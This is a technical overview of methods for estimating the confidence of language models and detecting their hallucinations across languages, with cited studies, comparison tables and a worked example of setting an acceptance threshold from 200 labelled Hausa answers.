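A developer can prompt a model to reason in English about a question in another language. In tests by Alfarano and colleagues, this made uncertainty estimates as reliable in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that accuracy was also more even across languages when models reasoned in English. The benefit was larger on difficult science questions than on school mathematics.

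Alfarano and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so their results may not apply to free-text answers. Asking for the answer in English is also a different change, and it may not help. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models in six languages, varying the language of the question, the answer and the instruction that asks the model whether its answer is true. On trivia, calibration was slightly worse for English answers to questions in other languages than for any other combination (an ECE of 30.3%, compared with at most 28.8%). On the two sets of free-text questions, AUROC was about two to three points higher when the answer was in the same language as the question or the instruction.

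Changing the language of the instruction changed average ECE by up to four points and AUROC by at most two. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three question sets, so English is not always the best choice. In an extreme case, a model assigned 100% confidence to a correct French answer when the instruction was in English or French, but less than 0.1% when it was in Chinese or Hindi.

Models may also ignore the requested language. In a sample that Yeom and colleagues checked by hand, only 34% of the responses requested in English were in English. A developer should check which language a model uses before concluding that English helps.

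Mitra and Agrawal tested a related remedy, which is to translate the prompt into English or give the model both versions. These are their average results for Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili, with accuracy first and ECE second:

| Model and task | Original language | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reading comprehension | 66% / 11% | 87% / 9% | 80% / 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 69% / 14% | 65% / 12% | 62% / 10% |
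| Qwen3 4B, exams | 33% / 14% | 35% / 17% | 46% / 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exams | 26% / 13% | 35% / 10% | 32% / 12% |

Using both versions was the most accurate choice for Qwen3 on exams and the least accurate for Llama on reading comprehension. Some answers that were correct with one version became wrong with both, especially in low-resource languages. English alone could also cause a failure. One model correctly answered a Bengali question about what vision depends on but returned a blank for the English version, possibly because of a formatting problem rather than a misunderstanding.

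Qwen3's accuracy on exams rose by 14 points with both versions, but its expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, by eight points. A threshold set before such a change may no longer be suitable, even if the model has become more accurate.

Translating only some questions could avoid part of the harm. Kang and Kim trained models to decide when to call a translator. Their training questions were English mathematics problems that GPT-4.1 had translated into Arabic, Thai and Swahili, so nobody had to label answers in those languages. The model attempted each question four times as written and four times using an English translation, and translation counted as useful if it raised the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way had an average accuracy 8.4 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. It mostly called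 the translator for low-resource languages, including Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in its training data. The method requires access to the model's weights, and these results concern accuracy, not confidence.

### Translating answers for an English detector

Another approach translates the question and the finished answer into English, then runs an English detector on them. This suits detectors that judge only text. A probe or a token-probability score would measure how the model processes the translation, which the model did not write.

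Karkani, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used this approach in Mu-SHROOM, the competition to find the hallucinated parts of answers. They did no training, and prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B with the original text, an English translation and a few examples. Their full system came first in Farsi and Czech.

The score was the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. Adding translations raised it from 56% to 69% in Farsi and from 62% to 71% in Hindi, but only from 45% to 47% in Spanish. The average gain over the 13 languages other than English was eight points. Part of this gain may come from using two models, because the version with translations combined the marks of Claude and Llama, while the version without them used one model at a time. Scores fell slightly in five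 languages on a second measure, which compared the system's probabilities with the share of annotators who had marked each character.

Karkani and colleagues also report that Google Translate worked much better than asking the models to translate. But the Google Translate scores are the same as those of their full system, which also showed each model the other's answer to the question, so some of the advantage probably comes from those extra answers.

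Translation errors depend heavily on the language. Yeom and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to translate two of their question sets among English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Reviewers found major defects in only one of the 144 items they checked in each set. For languages with much less text, translation can fail completely. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports that language models often hallucinated when translating Dinka and Kanuri into English. Some translations were unrelated to the source, while others kept the topic but changed the meaning or added invented content. For medical conversations, the whole output was often invented.

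If a translation into English changes an answer's meaning, an English detector will judge claims that were not in the original answer. A translation can also hide an error, for example by replacing a wrong but unfamiliar name with a well-known correct one. Speakers of the language should therefore check a sample of translations before a developer relies on the detector's scores.

### Checking answers against a text

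A detector that compares an answer with a reliable text does not depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch errors that the model makes consistently. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes a Mu-SHROOM system that works in three stages:

1. Retrieve text relevant to the question.
2. Use that text to identify false content in the answer.
3. Find the exact characters that express this content.

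Another entry, *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), gave Google's Gemini Pro retrieved text and a few examples. The entry came first in Spanish, third in English and fifth in German.

A small classifier can do the comparison with less computing power. Thoresen and Smart trained one with 140 million parameters on artificial errors, using 4,000 questions per language and no human labels. On errors of the same kind, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 in Danish and 0.86 in German. A classifier built on a different multilingual model scored 0.82 in Danish but only 0.48 in German, so good results in one language don't guarantee good results in another.

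The method is only as good as the text it can find, and a low-resource language may have few relevant articles. One common measure, FActScore, splits an answer into individual claims $A$ and calculates the share that a source supports:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{\text{claims in } A \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in } A}$$

Suppose nine of ten claims in a Yoruba biography are true. Checked against a short Yoruba article that mentions three of the true claims, the biography scores 30%. Checked against a longer English article that mentions seven, it scores 70%. Both scores are below the true figure of 90% because the measure counts any claim missing from the article as false.

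*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) used English Wikipedia to check text in other languages, on the assumption that it was more complete. It also included only languages with enough Wikipedia pages, which leaves out those where sources would be scarcest. English sources may work well for internationally known people but miss local officials or customs. In *Multi-FAct*, Shafayat, Kim and colleagues (2024) examined this problem by testing topics from different regions and trying non-English Wikipedia as the source.

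If no source covers a claim, the detector should report the claim as unchecked. Treating such claims as hallucinations would make a system withhold many true answers about local subjects.

### Asking the same question in several languages

A developer can also ask a question in several languages and measure how often the answers agree. For $L$ languages, a simple score for answer $a$ is

$$c(a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p_\ell(a)$$

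where $p_\ell(a)$ is the share of samples in language $\ell$ that give $a$. Take one answer each in English, German, Bengali and Hindi to the question about Irion County. Mertzon, which the model gave twice, scores 0.50 and the two wrong towns 0.25 each. A detector could therefore flag the Bengali answer without any labels.

The answers must be in a comparable form, which is easier for numbers than for names in different scripts. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) converts final answers to a shared form, such as numbers. It also has the model translate the questions, although these translations contain errors.

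Agreement is strong evidence only if the errors in different languages are mostly independent. Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions in each of three languages, its errors are independent, and each error is one of ten equally likely wrong answers. All three answers will be right on about 22% of questions, and all three will be the same wrong answer on fewer than 0.1%. Now suppose the model is equally accurate but gives the same wrong answer in every language on 20% of questions. When all three answers agree, they will be right only 63% of the time.

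Training can make agreement across languages a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* trains a model to bring its answers in each language closer to the combined answers across languages. If the combined answer is wrong, this training could spread the error to other languages.

A majority vote can also reject a correct answer about a local subject. On Yeom and colleagues' questions about particular cultures, accuracy averaged 61% when both the question and the answer were in the local language, and 49% when neither was. When answers to such a question disagree, those in the other languages may be wrong.

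Comparing different models reduces the risk that one model's misconception appears in every answer. When Karkani and colleagues showed Claude and Llama each other's answers and added a third set of marks, their Mu-SHROOM score rose by another four points on average. However, they warn that the second model's answer may itself be a hallucination and that the detector sometimes relies on it too heavily.

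### Which remedies work with closed models?

Some closed models return only text, without token probabilities or hidden states. Most of these remedies still work with such models:

| Remedy | Labelled answers needed in the language | What else it needs | Works with text-only access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold | About 200 or more | Any confidence score | Yes |
| Temperature scaling | About 100 to 500 | Probabilities | Only on stated percentages |
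| Reasoning in English | None, but a threshold needs some | A different prompt | Yes |
| Translation and an English detector | None, but a threshold needs some | A good translator | Yes, if the detector judges text |
| Checking against a text | None, but a test sample is advisable | Relevant sources | Yes |
| Agreement across languages | None, but a threshold needs some | Translations and comparable answers | Yes |
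| LACE | 1,000 in the main tests | Layer probabilities | No |

Someone who can see only a model's text output can't use token probabilities, which were the best calibrated in tests by Terranova and colleagues, or probes, which did best in tests by Datta and colleagues. This may matter less for large models, in which Alfarano and colleagues found that stated confidence worked better than token probabilities.

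To apply temperature scaling to a stated percentage, a developer can convert it to log-odds, divide by $T$ and convert it back. A stated confidence of 100% stays at 100% whatever $T$ is, so the developer has to cap such values below 100% first. Hedging phrases need a separate conversion to scores. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes doing this with human ratings, a small labelled sample or another language model. It warns that a phrase may reflect the model's learned style more than its knowledge.

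### From 200 labelled answers to a threshold

Suppose a developer runs a question-answering service in Hausa with a closed model. For each question, the service generates 20 answers and uses the share that agree with the most common one as its confidence score. The developer wants at least 90% of accepted answers to be correct. Hausa speakers mark the answers to 200 randomly chosen user questions, with these invented results:

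| Lowest confidence accepted | Answers accepted | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| 0.90 | 70 | 64 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 86 | 86% |
| 0.60 | 140 | 104 | 74% |
| None | 200 | 110 | 55% |

A threshold of 0.90 meets the target in this sample. It accepts 35% of all answers and withholds 46 of the 110 correct ones.

The 91% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 70 accepted answers. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 96%, so the service might give users wrong answers nearly twice as often as intended. Raising the threshold to 0.95 hardly changes the lower end of the interval, because the estimate is then based on only 40 answers.

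Choosing and testing the threshold on the same sample makes the result look slightly better than it is. The developer could use 100 labels to choose the threshold and the other 100 to test it. But if 32 of 35 accepted answers in the test half were correct, the interval for accuracy would be wide, from 78% to 97%.

Keeping the threshold at 0.90 and labelling only new answers that pass it is more efficient. If 183 of 200 such answers were correct, the interval would narrow to between 87% and 95%. Showing with the same method that accuracy is above 90% would take about 1,700 accepted answers if the observed share of correct answers stayed at 91.4%. A developer who labelled a random sample instead would have to label nearly 5,000 answers to find that many that passed.

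These intervals assume that the labels are correct. Using a language model to mark the answers would save work but could shift the threshold. In Yeom and colleagues' sample of questions about particular cultures, the automatic judge marked 14 percentage points fewer Hindi answers correct than human reviewers did. If a judge wrongly rejected 10% of the correct answers above the Hausa threshold, measured accuracy above the threshold would fall from 91% to about 82%, and the developer would raise the threshold unnecessarily. On exam questions, Yeom and colleagues' judge was too lenient, marking 66% of answers correct when reviewers accepted 38%. A threshold based on those labels would let through too many wrong answers.
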